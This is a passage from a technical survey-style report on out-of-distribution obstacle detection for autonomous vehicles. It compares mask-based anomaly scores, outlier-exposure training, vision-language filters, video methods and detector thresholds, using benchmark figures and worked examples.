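*Figures from Shoeb and colleagues. FPR95 counts unknown pixels as positive.*

All five methods have a higher AP on the obstacle track than maximum softmax, which reached 15.72%. Their outlines are less impressive, and even DaCUP has a mean F1 of only 46%.

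### Running time and image size

Reconstruction is slow because its steps have to run one after another, though a faster graphics card shortens each one. The generator needs the finished label map before it can produce an image for the comparison step. SynBoost also has to extract features from the original and generated images to compute its difference map.

Any delay adds to the stopping distance. If the generator and the comparison network each take 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres while they run, compared with a total stopping distance of about 39 metres in the example specification.

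Shrinking the images saves time and memory but makes small obstacles harder to find. SynBoost runs its segmentation network on images 2,048 pixels wide, its generator on images half that width and its comparison network on images a quarter of that width. At 40 metres, the smallest obstacle in the specification is about 9 pixels high in the full image and about 2 pixels high in the comparison network's input.

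Faster networks involve a similar compromise. The SynBoost team built a lighter version whose segmentation network scored 70.6% mIoU on Cityscapes instead of 83.5%. The lighter version's AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was 36.0%, down from 55.1% but still far above the 5.7% that the team measured for its own version of image resynthesis.

Reconstruction methods need extra computation, but they suit a vehicle whose segmentation network must stay unchanged. Image resynthesis and SynBoost are added to a trained network without changing it, so its accuracy on known classes stays the same.

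### Mask2Former and its object queries

Four of the five methods with the highest AP on the obstacle track in Shoeb and colleagues' survey use Mask2Former, a network that predicts masks. A mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to a region. For an input image, Mask2Former works as follows:

1. The backbone, its main image-processing network, computes features at several scales. A second part combines them into a feature vector for each pixel.
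2. A transformer decoder updates a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, using those features. There are usually 100 queries.
3. Each query n produces a mask value mₙ(x) for every pixel x, as well as probabilities pₙ(k) for the known classes and for "no object".
4. The network adds up the evidence for each known class k:

L_k(x) = Σₙ pₙ(k) mₙ(x)

L_k(x) is high only if some query both covers the pixel and assigns its region to class k. These totals need not sum to one at each pixel, so all 19 can be close to zero, unlike the softmax probabilities of an ordinary segmentation network.

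Training pairs the true region of each class with the query that fits it best. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that queries specialise as a result, with one query producing most of the prediction for each class. To test how independent the queries were, they removed all but the specialised query for a class. Accuracy on Cityscapes hardly changed for most classes but fell for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. The queries therefore behave roughly like separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class.

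### Deriving the "rejected by all" score

If each class has its own yes-or-no classifier, an unknown object is one that every classifier rejects. RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this into a score. Let σ be a function that converts the total L_k(x) into an estimated probability that pixel x belongs to class k. A pixel can have only one class, so the probabilities of the known classes add up:

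P(unknown | x) = 1 − Σₖ σ(L_k(x))

The constant 1 does not affect which pixels score higher. Nayal and colleagues drop it and use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, for σ:

RbA(x) = −Σₖ tanh(L_k(x))

The score is close to 0 when no known class has much support and becomes more negative as support grows.

For a pixel on ordinary asphalt, the road query gives a mask value of 0.97 and a 98% probability that its region is road, which adds 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.95 to the road total. A sidewalk query adds 0.02 to the sidewalk total. The pixel's score is −(tanh 0.95 + tanh 0.02) = −(0.74 + 0.02) = −0.76.

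At a pixel on a pallet, the road mask has a value of only 0.05, so the road total is also 0.05. A car query covers the pallet weakly and contributes 0.06. The score is −(0.05 + 0.06) = −0.11, which is correctly higher than the score for asphalt.

A pixel on the boundary between road and sidewalk shows how RbA differs from the maximum logit, which uses only the largest total:

| Pixel | Road total | Sidewalk total | Car total | Maximum-logit score | RbA |
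|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
| Boundary | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.00 | −0.49 | −0.90 |
| Pallet | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.11 |

The maximum logit scores the boundary as more anomalous than the asphalt, which is a common cause of false alarms. RbA adds the scores of both classes, so the boundary no longer stands out. The same applies to ambiguous background where several classes have low scores.

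RbA is useful for ranking pixels, but it is not a calibrated probability. Even a pixel with a road total of 1 has a tanh value of only 0.76, so the formula would give it a 24% probability of being unknown. The shape of the tanh curve is also the only reason the boundary pixel scores as more familiar than plain asphalt.

### How much of the gain comes from the network

RbA needs no proxy outliers, although training with them improves it. In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues report an AP of 87.85% on the obstacle track without them and 95.12% with them. FPR95, the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, falls from 3.33% to 0.08%. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image, false-alarm pixels fall from about 16,650 to 400. Nayal and colleagues, who introduced RbA, report a lower AP of 91.8% for the version trained with outliers, so the survey's figure probably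 comes from a different model.

Most of the improvement over older scores comes from the network. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists an AP of 24.44% on RoadAnomaly for the maximum logit with an ordinary segmentation network. With Mask2Former, the maximum logit reaches 77.31%, and RbA reaches 78.45%, both without outlier training. RbA's formula makes a larger difference to false alarms, reducing FPR95 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 22.14% to 10.63%.

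When Nayal and colleagues replaced RbA's transformer backbone, Swin-B, with ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, its AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 78.5% to 38.1%. They also found that RbA detected unknown objects better with one decoder layer than with the usual nine, even though more layers improved accuracy on known classes. The network with the best Cityscapes score may therefore not be the best at finding obstacles.

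RbA fails when a known-class mask covers an unknown object. In examples from Nayal and colleagues, it classified tractors and boats as cars or trucks, distant animals as pedestrians, and a toy car as a real one. A single image may not be enough to tell a toy car from a real one, since a small nearby car can look the same as a large distant one. Lidar could help because it measures distance.

### EAM, Mask2Anomaly, UNO and Maskomaly

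Several other methods start from Mask2Former but change its training or its score:

- EAM combines scores from whole masks with scores from individual pixels. It uses Mask2Former's "no object" class during outlier training, which teaches the known-class masks to avoid proxy outliers.
- Mask2Anomaly adds a contrastive loss, a training objective that pushes the masks of known classes and proxy outliers apart. It also changes the decoder's attention so that each query considers background as well as foreground.
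- UNO extends EAM with an extra query that learns to outline proxy outliers. Its final score combines this query's output with the "no object" score.
- Maskomaly requires no further training and works only with the masks of a finished Mask2Former network.

Maskomaly builds a rejection map and an acceptance map. The rejection map starts at 1 everywhere. For each query that assigns its region to a known class with enough confidence, such as 70%, Maskomaly lowers the map to 1 − mₙ(x) · max pₙ wherever that value is smaller. In the example above, asphalt drops to 0.05 and the pallet only to 0.95. The acceptance map collects the masks of a few queries that tend to respond to unusual objects. The final score is 0.6 times the rejection map plus 0.4 times the acceptance map.

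The weak point is the choice of those few queries. The original version uses queries 31, 32, 49 and 83, which its developers picked by observing their behaviour. Query numbers have no fixed meaning, so a retrained network may need different queries. The team would then need images of unusual objects to choose them, even though the method needs no outlier training.

### Good pixel scores and incomplete obstacles

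RbA has the best AP and FPR95 of these methods on the obstacle track, but it is much weaker at outlining and counting obstacles:

| Method | Outlier training | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 87.85% | 3.33% | 47.44% | 56.16% | 50.42% |
| RbA | Yes | 95.12% | 0.08% | 53.34% | 59.08% | 57.44% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 93.22% | 0.20% | 55.72% | 75.42% | 68.15% |
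| EAM | Yes | 92.87% | 0.52% | 65.85% | 76.50% | 75.58% |
| UNO | Yes | 93.19% | 0.16% | 70.97% | 72.17% | 77.65% |

*Obstacle-track figures from Shoeb and colleagues.*

UNO's AP is two points lower than RbA's, but its F1 is 20 points higher. Its outlines cover obstacles more completely, and a larger part of each predicted region lies on a real obstacle. This is probably because UNO learns to produce a mask for the unknown object. RbA infers the object from a lack of support for any known class, so its outline depends on where the surrounding masks end.

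UNO looks like the better starting point for an alarm that reports separate objects, although the ranking may change once the threshold is fixed in advance.

Strong results on unfamiliar roads also don't guarantee strong results on familiar ones. RbA with outlier training has an FPR95 of 0.08% on the obstacle track but 22.57% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where PixOOD, which uses no proxy outliers, has 4.46%. RbA's rate is probably higher there because known-class masks cover some of the small Lost and Found objects.

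### Proposals from Segment Anything

Segment Anything, or SAM, is a large model that outlines an object indicated by a prompt, such as a point or a box, without naming it. Shoeb and colleagues describe methods that prompt SAM with alarms from an existing OOD detector. SAM then merges scattered alarms into complete regions and removes some false ones. If the detector misses an object, SAM gets no prompt for it and cannot recover it.

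The LR method combines SAM's features with a likelihood ratio and proxy outliers. It has the highest mean F1 in the survey on both road tests, but its FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is 100%. Missing proposals would explain this combination.

*OoDDINO* (2025) combines an object-level anomaly detector with a pixel-level one. It also uses object proposals, but to set separate thresholds for foreground and background. A single threshold can be too low for a cluttered background and too high for parts of an obstacle. Separate thresholds could reduce both errors if the object-level detector finds the right regions.

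### Checks with vision-language models

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. It can measure how well an image matches a written description, so a detector can use it to check whether a suspicious region shows something ordinary.

Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, used CLIP to reduce false alarms on trees and sky. They wrote descriptions of the Cityscapes classes and encoded them with CLIP. From these encodings they produced a second set of class scores, which they combined with the scores of a trained Mask2Anomaly network.

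On RoadAnomaly, AP rose from 79.74% for the maximum logit to 82.65%, while FPR95 stayed at 13.35%. On the public obstacle-track images, the method gave the same results as the maximum logit. The text descriptions seem to help with large background regions, but these results don't show that they help find small obstacles.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, from July 2026, applies CLIP more selectively. It adds the following steps to Maskomaly:

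1. Take the mask of the query that responds to road.
2. Trace the outline of the road and fill it in.
3. Mark the gaps inside the outline that the original road mask left uncovered.
4. Compare each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If CLIP is more than 80% confident in one of them, treat the gap as a known object. Otherwise, give it an OOD score of 0.99.

The filter raised Maskomaly's AP on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images from 17.20% to 67.41% and lowered FPR95 from 35.72% to 11.20%. Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised AP to 75.01%. On the obstacle track, AP rose from 88.47% to 93.15%, but this comparison used only the 30 public images, so the result is not directly comparable with the test figures for RbA or UNO.

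The gain on Lost and Found shows how useful it can be to know the road area. Relying on the road area also creates new ways to miss an obstacle. If the road mask covers a pallet, CLIP has no gap to check. An object at the edge of the road may change the mask's outline instead of leaving a gap inside it. Developers should therefore test obstacles near kerbs separately from those in the middle of the lane.

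### Using several video frames

A real obstacle usually stays in view for many frames, while a false alarm may appear in only one. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested whether video could make detection more reliable. They prepared four sets of road videos and adapted SAM 2, the video version of Segment Anything, to predict known classes. Their method, CC-SAM2, gives a pixel a high OOD score when the pixel scores low for every known class.

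| Video set | FPR95, CC-SAM2 | FPR95, best image method | F1, CC-SAM2 | F1, best image method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 6.22% | 22.81% | 14.70% | 46.67% |
| SOS | 3.69% | 7.67% | 28.14% | 31.97% |
| LidarSOD | 25.56% | 26.14% | 3.25% | 14.90% |
| Apolloscape Road-Obstacle | 3.90% | 64.62% | 0.48% | 0.47% |

*The best image method differs between columns and datasets.*

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four sets, but image methods have a better component-level F1 on three of them. The exception is Apolloscape Road-Obstacle, which has much longer recordings than the others. No method finds obstacles reliably on that set, where CC-SAM2 has the highest AP of the six methods tested, at 2.13%.

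It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using video. In a separate test on SOS, increasing the input from two frames to eight reduced CC-SAM2's AP from 65.29% to 16.92%. Rai and colleagues note that these frames were recorded only three times a second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 4.6 metres between frames, so an obstacle can change a lot in size and position. More closely spaced frames might work better, but part of CC-SAM2's advantage may come from SAM 2's large pretrained backbone.

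Video methods are not always more consistent between frames either. Rai and colleagues measured whether obstacle and background pixels kept the correct label throughout a sequence. On SOS, the maximum logit, applied to each image separately, scored 60.21, while the video method CC-SAM2 scored 43.27.

### Choosing a method for the example vehicle

Mask-based methods have the strongest results, but they are harder to add to an existing vehicle than a simple output score. RbA, EAM and UNO depend on Mask2Former's queries and usually do not transfer to other designs, so a team with an ordinary segmentation network would have to replace it or run a second one. Shoeb and colleagues also report that the versions they surveyed use a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which they consider impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

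A smaller backbone may be enough with the right training. Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 93.22% on the obstacle track, and Gao and colleagues describe the released model as using the much smaller ResNet-50. The team should measure both accuracy and speed on the vehicle's own computer, since benchmark figures and parameter counts don't show the delay between an image and an alarm.

Any system that relies on proposals also needs a way to detect objects that receive none. For example, the team could use SAM to refine the outlines of alarms but keep the original pixel scores wherever SAM produces no mask. When the team reviews missed obstacles, it should separate those covered by a known-class mask from those that never received a proposal. More proposals may solve the second problem, but the first requires training the network to better distinguish known from unknown objects.

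## Training with pasted and synthetic outliers

A network can learn to separate known from unknown objects more easily if its training includes some objects outside the class list. This is called outlier exposure, and the objects that stand in for unknown ones are called proxy outliers. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to a method for whole images, which other researchers adapted to individual pixels. Versions for object detectors and lidar networks use artificial features or altered scans. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the six methods with the highest AP on the obstacle track all use outlier exposure.

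### The procedure

For a camera segmentation network, a typical procedure has five steps:

1. Choose proxy objects from a general photo collection, leaving out all known classes and any object types reserved for testing.
2. Cut each object out along its labelled outline.
3. Paste it into a driving image and mark its pixels as outliers.
4. Fine-tune the trained network so that it still labels ordinary pixels correctly but gives the marked pixels a high OOD score.
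5. Measure accuracy on the known classes again.

The pasted image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·o, where x is the driving image, o is the image containing the proxy object, and m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The objects usually come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. For the example vehicle, some of the pasted objects should be only 9 pixels high, which is how tall the smallest obstacle in the specification appears at 40 metres.

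### Entropy maximisation

Entropy maximisation trains the network to be as uncertain as possible about proxy outliers. Chan and colleagues give its loss as a weighted sum:

L = (1 − λ) · L_known + λ · L_proxy

L_known is the ordinary segmentation loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. For a proxy pixel, the second part is

L_proxy = −(1/K) Σ log pₖ

where K is the number of known classes. This loss is lowest when all K probabilities are equal, which is also when entropy is highest. With 19 classes, a pixel that the network labels "road" with 94% probability has a loss of about 5.4 if the other classes share the rest equally. At equal probabilities, the loss falls to its minimum of 2.9.

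The derivative of L_proxy with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1/K. Training therefore lowers the logits of classes with above-average probability and raises the others. These changes add up to zero, so the loss evens out the logits without directly lowering their average.

A network trained this way also becomes more uncertain about some ordinary pixels. Chan and colleagues counted 1,215 false regions and 415 missed obstacles on Lost and Found with a threshold at half the maximum entropy. They added a meta-classifier, a small model that discards some regions based on features such as their shape, location and uncertainty. False regions fell to 145, while missed obstacles rose only to 447.

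### The gain on a DINOv2 network

Most published comparisons of outlier exposure also use different networks, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Shoeb and colleagues avoided this by testing softmax entropy on the same DINOv2 network with and without training on COCO outliers. The table also includes results for the maximum logit without outlier training.

| Test set | Score | COCO outliers | AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
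|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Maximum logit | No | 60.19% | 12.88% | 41.32% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Entropy | No | 36.87% | 14.86% | 30.37% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Entropy | Yes | 85.42% | 1.15% | 58.80% |
| Obstacle track | Maximum logit | No | 42.73% | 4.26% | 21.89% |
| Obstacle track | Entropy | No | 42.73% | 4.27% | 15.04% |
| Obstacle track | Entropy | Yes | 81.51% | 0.99% | 38.92% |

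*FPR95 counts unknown pixels as positive.*

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, outlier training raised the AP of entropy by 49 points. The practical gain is only 25 points, because a team without outlier data could have used the maximum logit instead of entropy. If the road fills 500,000 pixels, outlier training reduces entropy's false alarms at 95% recall from about 74,000 pixels to 6,000.

The trained version reaches an AP of 85.42%, slightly higher than any specialised method in the survey's main table for this test set. A simple loss on a strong pretrained network can therefore compete with much more complicated designs. However, the trained version's component-level F1 on the obstacle track is only half of UNO's, so it is much less useful for outlining separate obstacles.

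### The loss of accuracy on known classes

Outlier training reduced the DINOv2 network's mIoU on Cityscapes by about 2 points, from 83%. Other measurements vary:

| Method | mIoU lost, in points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 0.95 | Liu, Ding and colleagues |
| Entropy maximisation | 1.6 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| PEBAL | 0.2–0.7 | Tian and colleagues |
| PEBAL | 1.27 | Liu, Ding and colleagues |
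| RbA | 2.5 | Shoeb and colleagues |

The 1.6 points may be a more exact figure for the DINOv2 experiment. The two estimates for PEBAL come from overlapping teams. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) later retested it. For RbA, Zhao and colleagues describe a lightweight version that updates few parameters and does not reduce known-class accuracy, which conflicts with the loss of 2.5 points. The two surveys may be describing different versions.

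An average can also hide a serious loss in one class. With 19 classes, a drop of 2 points in mIoU could mean a loss of 2 points in every class or 38 points in a single one. Liu, Ding and colleagues warn that a retrained network can mislabel pixels from less common classes, such as fence and sidewalk, as road. A vehicle could mistake sidewalk for road on any street, whereas unknown obstacles are rare. Developers should therefore compare accuracy class by class and limit the acceptable loss in each, especially for people and riders.

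### PEBAL's energy and abstention losses

PEBAL, short for "pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning", trains on the energy score, E. Its energy loss has a different target for each kind of pixel:

- Ordinary pixels: max(0, E + 12)², which pushes energy down to −12 or lower.
- Proxy pixels: max(0, −6 − E)², which pushes energy up to −6 or higher.

At an energy of −10, an ordinary pixel has a loss of 4 and a proxy pixel has a loss of 16. Raising a proxy pixel's energy means lowering its known-class logits, whereas entropy maximisation only makes them more equal.

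PEBAL also adds a twentieth class, which lets the network abstain from choosing a known one. The abstention loss is

−log(q_y + q₂₀ / a), with a = E²

where q_y is the network's output for the correct class and q₂₀ its output for the extra class. If q₂₀ is 1 and q_y is 0, the loss is log a. That is 5.0 for a familiar pixel with an energy of −12 but only 2.2 for an unfamiliar one with an energy of −3. Abstaining therefore costs less where the energy is already high. Two further terms favour smooth score maps with few alarms. After training, the OOD score is the energy of the 19 known classes, smoothed over neighbouring pixels.

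On the Lost and Found test images, where scoring covers only the road, Tian and colleagues measured an AP of 66.37% for energy without outlier training and 78.29% for PEBAL. FPR95 fell from 15.69% to 0.81%. PEBAL updates only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million parameters, while their version of entropy maximisation updates 137.1 million.

### Poor transfer to new roads

PEBAL's results depend heavily on the test set. Liu, Ding and colleagues collected the following results for methods that use the same type of DeepLabv3+ network:

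| Method | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Obstacle track | Anomaly track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 86.55% | 29.96% | 85.07% | 85.47% |
| PEBAL | 92.38% | 44.17% | 4.98% | 49.14% |
| SynBoost | 72.59% | 43.22% | 71.34% | 56.44% |
| RPL | 95.96% | 53.99% | 85.93% | 83.49% |

*AP on hidden test images.*

On the obstacle track, PEBAL does worse than even maximum softmax, which uses no outlier training, apparently because PEBAL also flags large amounts of ordinary road. In the component-level results in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, PEBAL covers obstacles better than maximum softmax, with a mean sIoU of 30% compared with 20%. But its mean PPV is below 8%, so on average more than 92% of each predicted region lies outside the obstacles.

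Liu, Ding and colleagues, who include PEBAL's two lead developers, blame the change in surroundings. PEBAL trains each pixel's anomaly score separately, without teaching the network how unknown objects differ from ordinary surroundings in other places. The network can then give high scores to unfamiliar but harmless surfaces and low scores to small obstacles.

The energy loss alone probably does not explain PEBAL's failure. When the same team used PEBAL's type of energy loss to train a separate module, AP on the 30 public obstacle-track images was 71.40%, compared with about 10% for PEBAL itself. The cause may therefore be the abstention loss, the changes to the network's last block, or both. Entropy maximisation transfers well to the obstacle track, so not all outlier exposure fails there. Good results on Cityscapes-like roads are not enough evidence to choose any of these methods for the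 example vehicle.

### RPL's separate module

RPL, or residual pattern learning, keeps the trained segmentation network frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. A small added module reads features from the middle of the network and computes a correction:

- Known-class output: head(g(h))
- Output for OOD detection: head(g(h) + r(h))

Here h is the feature vector, g is the next part of the original network, r is the new module, and "head" is the final part that computes the logits. The vehicle takes its class labels from the first output, so known-class accuracy stays the same until an alarm overrides a label.

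On ordinary pixels, training pushes the labels and entropy of the second output towards those of the first. On proxy pixels, the loss is max(0, −E), which pushes negative energy up to zero. The module learns to leave familiar features nearly unchanged and to lower the known-class logits for unfamiliar ones.

A further loss compares pairs of pixels, pulling their features together if both are ordinary or both are proxy pixels, and pushing them apart otherwise. Some pairs come from the original COCO photographs, so the module also trains on proxy objects outside city streets. Adding this loss raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 63.0% to 71.6% and reduced false alarms on ordinary Cityscapes images from 4,361 to 1,949 pixels per image at a fixed threshold. These results support the view that training needs more varied surroundings.

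The weight of the proxy loss also needs care, because doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 increased false alarms from 4,361 to 10,785 pixels per image in a version without the pairwise loss. The team should include obstacle-free images of its own roads when choosing this weight.

### Learned likelihood ratios

PixOOD has to assume a density for unknown objects, but proxy outliers make it possible to learn one. *UEM*, short for "unknown estimation module", is the method in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024). Its training has two stages. The segmentation network first learns the known classes, and its weights are then frozen. In the second stage, a small module learns one distribution for proxy pixels and another for ordinary pixels in general. The OOD score is a log-likelihood ratio that combines the module's output with the network's class probabilities:

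s = log(p_out / p_in)

UEM has an AP of 94.38% and an FPR95 of 0.10% on the obstacle track, and an AP of 81.04% and an FPR95 of 1.45% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. It therefore performs well on both new and familiar roads, although its mean F1 is below 50% on both. Shoeb and colleagues report that DINOv2 features worked better for UEM than Swin or CLIP features, so some of its success again comes from the pretrained network.

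A learned ratio can miss objects that differ from ordinary data in a different way than the proxies do. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with ordinary data centred on 0 and outliers on 2, the ratio scores x = −3 as very familiar. It would therefore miss a real unknown object there, while a density score would flag it. The developers could keep a simple distance score as a second check, but this would cause more false alarms.

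The LR method, from *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024), applies a likelihood ratio to whole regions. Segment Anything divides the image into segments, and the method compares each segment's features with the feature distributions of free road and of obstacles. Estimating these distributions with nearest neighbours worked better than using Gaussian mixtures or normalising flows. A segment counts as an obstacle if the obstacle distribution fits it better than the road distribution does, so the method needs no separately chosen threshold.

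Its main weakness is that it can miss small objects, which explains the FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Segment Anything takes a regular grid of points as prompts, and a small object between two points may get no segment. The grid would need about 26,000 points in a two-megapixel image to guarantee a point on every obstacle 9 pixels high and wide. Placing points only where the segmentation network is uncertain would save time but miss objects that the network misclassifies with confidence.

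Separate modules solve the accuracy problem but can produce conflicting outputs. Zhao and colleagues note that an alarm may not match any object in the ordinary segmentation map, which could cause errors in the planning software. Developers need a fixed rule for such cases. For example, an alarm in the vehicle's path could override a "road" label, while a "person" label would be kept alongside the alarm.

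### Sources of proxy outliers

Researchers use several sources of proxies, and the choice affects what the network can learn.

Chan and colleagues used whole COCO photographs as outliers. This is simple, but Tian and colleagues argue that images without ordinary pixels make training unstable in their own method and can harm performance on the known classes. Whole photographs also differ from real driving scenes, where an obstacle takes up a small part of a familiar view.

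**Pasted objects.** Pasting places objects from COCO or ADE20K, another labelled photo collection, next to ordinary road pixels. These objects can look as out of place as those pasted into Fishyscapes Static.

**Void regions** are already part of the driving images, so they have the same lighting and come from the same camera. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, a network with an extra class trained on void regions had an AP of 4.8% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 10.4% on the obstacle track. Entropy maximisation with COCO reached 77.9% and 76.0%. They conclude that COCO is the better source, but the two methods also use different losses. SynBoost also uses void regions and does much better than the network with the extra class, so void regions can be useful in a different design.

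**Inpainted objects.** A generative image model can draw a new object into a driving scene. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called POC. A segmentation model that accepts text finds a suitable area, such as the road, and the image model Stable Diffusion fills part of it from a description such as "a good photo of a cat". The segmentation model then outlines the cat, and POC rejects the image if the model finds none. POC blends the new object into the original photograph with a soft edge, which can preserve shadows and reflections.

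De Jorge and colleagues compared inpainting with pasting by training three methods on the same COCO classes in both forms. They also tried 25 inpainted object types that are more likely to appear on a street.

| Test and method | No outliers | Pasted COCO | Inpainted COCO classes | Inpainted street objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Mask2Anomaly | 36.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
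| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, RPL | 1.6% | 58.4% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, RbA | 61.0% | 70.9% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Obstacle track, Mask2Anomaly | 73.6% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Obstacle track, RPL | 45.2% | 94.3% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Obstacle track, RbA | 95.9% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

*AP. The obstacle-track values are higher than those on the leaderboard, so they are comparable only within this table.*

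For the same classes, inpainting improves AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found by 8 to 11 points. It makes little difference on the obstacle track, and on the anomaly track RPL's AP falls from 78.3% to 68.0%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that realistic Cityscapes images help less when the test scenes look very different from Cityscapes. Inpainting is therefore most promising when developers can apply it to images from the vehicle's own roads and camera.

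Newer image models may not produce better proxies. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), a study of general photographs, found that stronger models such as Flux and Qwen Image tend to be worse at generating objects that do not belong in a scene. Driving outliers, such as an armchair in a traffic lane, are objects of this kind. The study also found that ordinary inpainting struggles with small objects, so its method enlarges the area before inpainting and shrinks the result afterwards.

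### Paste edges and over-sensitive networks

A network may learn to detect the pasting instead of the object, and Tian and colleagues' tests show why this is a concern. When they trained PEBAL with outliers from a randomly chosen 1% of COCO's classes, in practice a single class, it still reached 86% AP on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, compared with 92% with three quarters of the classes. The network may have learned a general idea of an object that does not belong, or the signs of pasting.

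De Jorge and colleagues' results suggest that paste edges are only part of the explanation. On Fishyscapes Static, RPL's AP was 89.6% after training with pasted objects and 95.1% with inpainted ones, and RbA also did better with inpainting. If paste edges were the main cue, training with pasted objects should have worked best there, because the test objects are also pasted.

Inpainting can leave traces, so de Jorge and colleagues added generated cars and people, as well as unknown objects, to their test images. A detector that flags everything synthetic would produce false alarms on the cars and people. The team can run the same check by cutting cars from some of its images and pasting them into others. If the detector flags the pasted cars much more often than the originals, it has probably learned to recognise editing.

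Outlier training can also make a network too sensitive to harmless differences. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, found overly high uncertainty for known objects with unusual appearances, such as cars in different colours and pedestrians in different clothes. To address this, they trained on generated images that combine new objects with changed conditions.

### Whether a proxy type is still unknown

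Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects are still out-of-distribution once a model has trained on them. An armchair is outside the 19 known classes in the example vehicle's specification even if armchairs served as proxies in training, so an alarm on one is still correct. But detecting an armchair would then no longer show that the detector can find a type of object it has never seen.

Existing evidence suggests that matching the proxy types to the test types gives only a limited advantage. De Jorge and colleagues' 25 street objects were the same types as those in their generated test sets. On the Cityscapes version, RPL's AP was 93.2% after training on those types and 94.3% after training on the COCO classes. Mask2Anomaly did better with the matched types, at 95.8% compared with 94.7% for COCO. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the larger number of COCO classes may make up for the poorer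 match. These results may not carry over to real obstacles, because the same generator made the training and test objects.

Shoeb and colleagues noted in 2025 that little research had examined how the choice of outliers affects detection. Developers can test this on their own vehicle by dividing object types into two groups, A and B, with similar sizes and materials. They train one detector with proxy outliers from group A and another with the same number from group B, then test both detectors on real staged objects from both groups.

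| Proxies used in training | Found in group A | Found in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% |
| Group B | 70% | 75% |

*Invented results.*

In this example, training on a type improves detection by 10 points for group A and 15 for group B, an average of 12.5. Because both detectors are tested on the same objects, this result does not depend on one group being easier to find. The detectors found 60% and 70% of objects whose types were missing from training. The average of 65%, measured at the false positive rate the vehicle will use, is the fairer figure to compare with Y in the specification.

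## Flagging unknown objects in camera object detectors

An object detector gives the planning software separate objects to track, each with a box and a class. Unlike a segmentation network, it may produce no output for an unknown object, so there is nothing to score.

### Flagged, misnamed and ignored objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes two thresholds that determine what happens to an unknown object. A detector keeps only candidate boxes with a confidence above the first threshold, t*, then compares each remaining box's OOD score with the second, τ. Developers usually choose the t* that gives the best mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors, on the known classes. They set τ so that 95% of the boxes on ID images pass.

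If a deer steps onto the road, there are three possible results:

- **Flagged:** a box around the deer passes t*, and its OOD score is above τ.
- **Misnamed:** a box passes t*, but its OOD score is below τ, so the vehicle treats the deer as a known class such as "pedestrian".
- **Ignored:** no box around the deer passes t*.

Training makes a detector likely to ignore unknown objects, because it learns to treat everything outside its classes as background. A better OOD score cannot flag an object the detector has ignored, just as it cannot reveal a missed pedestrian. Misclassifying a deer is often less dangerous than missing it, because the vehicle may still brake.

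### Virtual outliers in VOS

Outlier exposure usually requires images of proxy objects. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoid this by creating outliers directly as feature vectors. VOS, short for "virtual outlier synthesis", works as follows:

1. Take the feature vector of each training object from the layer before the class logits.
2. Compute a mean μₖ for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes.
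3. Draw random vectors from the normal distribution N(μₖ, Σ) and keep only those with a density below a small limit ε.
4. Train the detector to distinguish these virtual outliers from real objects.

For a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a limit of 0.0044 would keep only vectors more than three standard deviations from the mean. The virtual outliers therefore lie at the edges of the known classes.

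The training uses a weighted version of the energy score:

E = −log Σ wₖ exp(zₖ)

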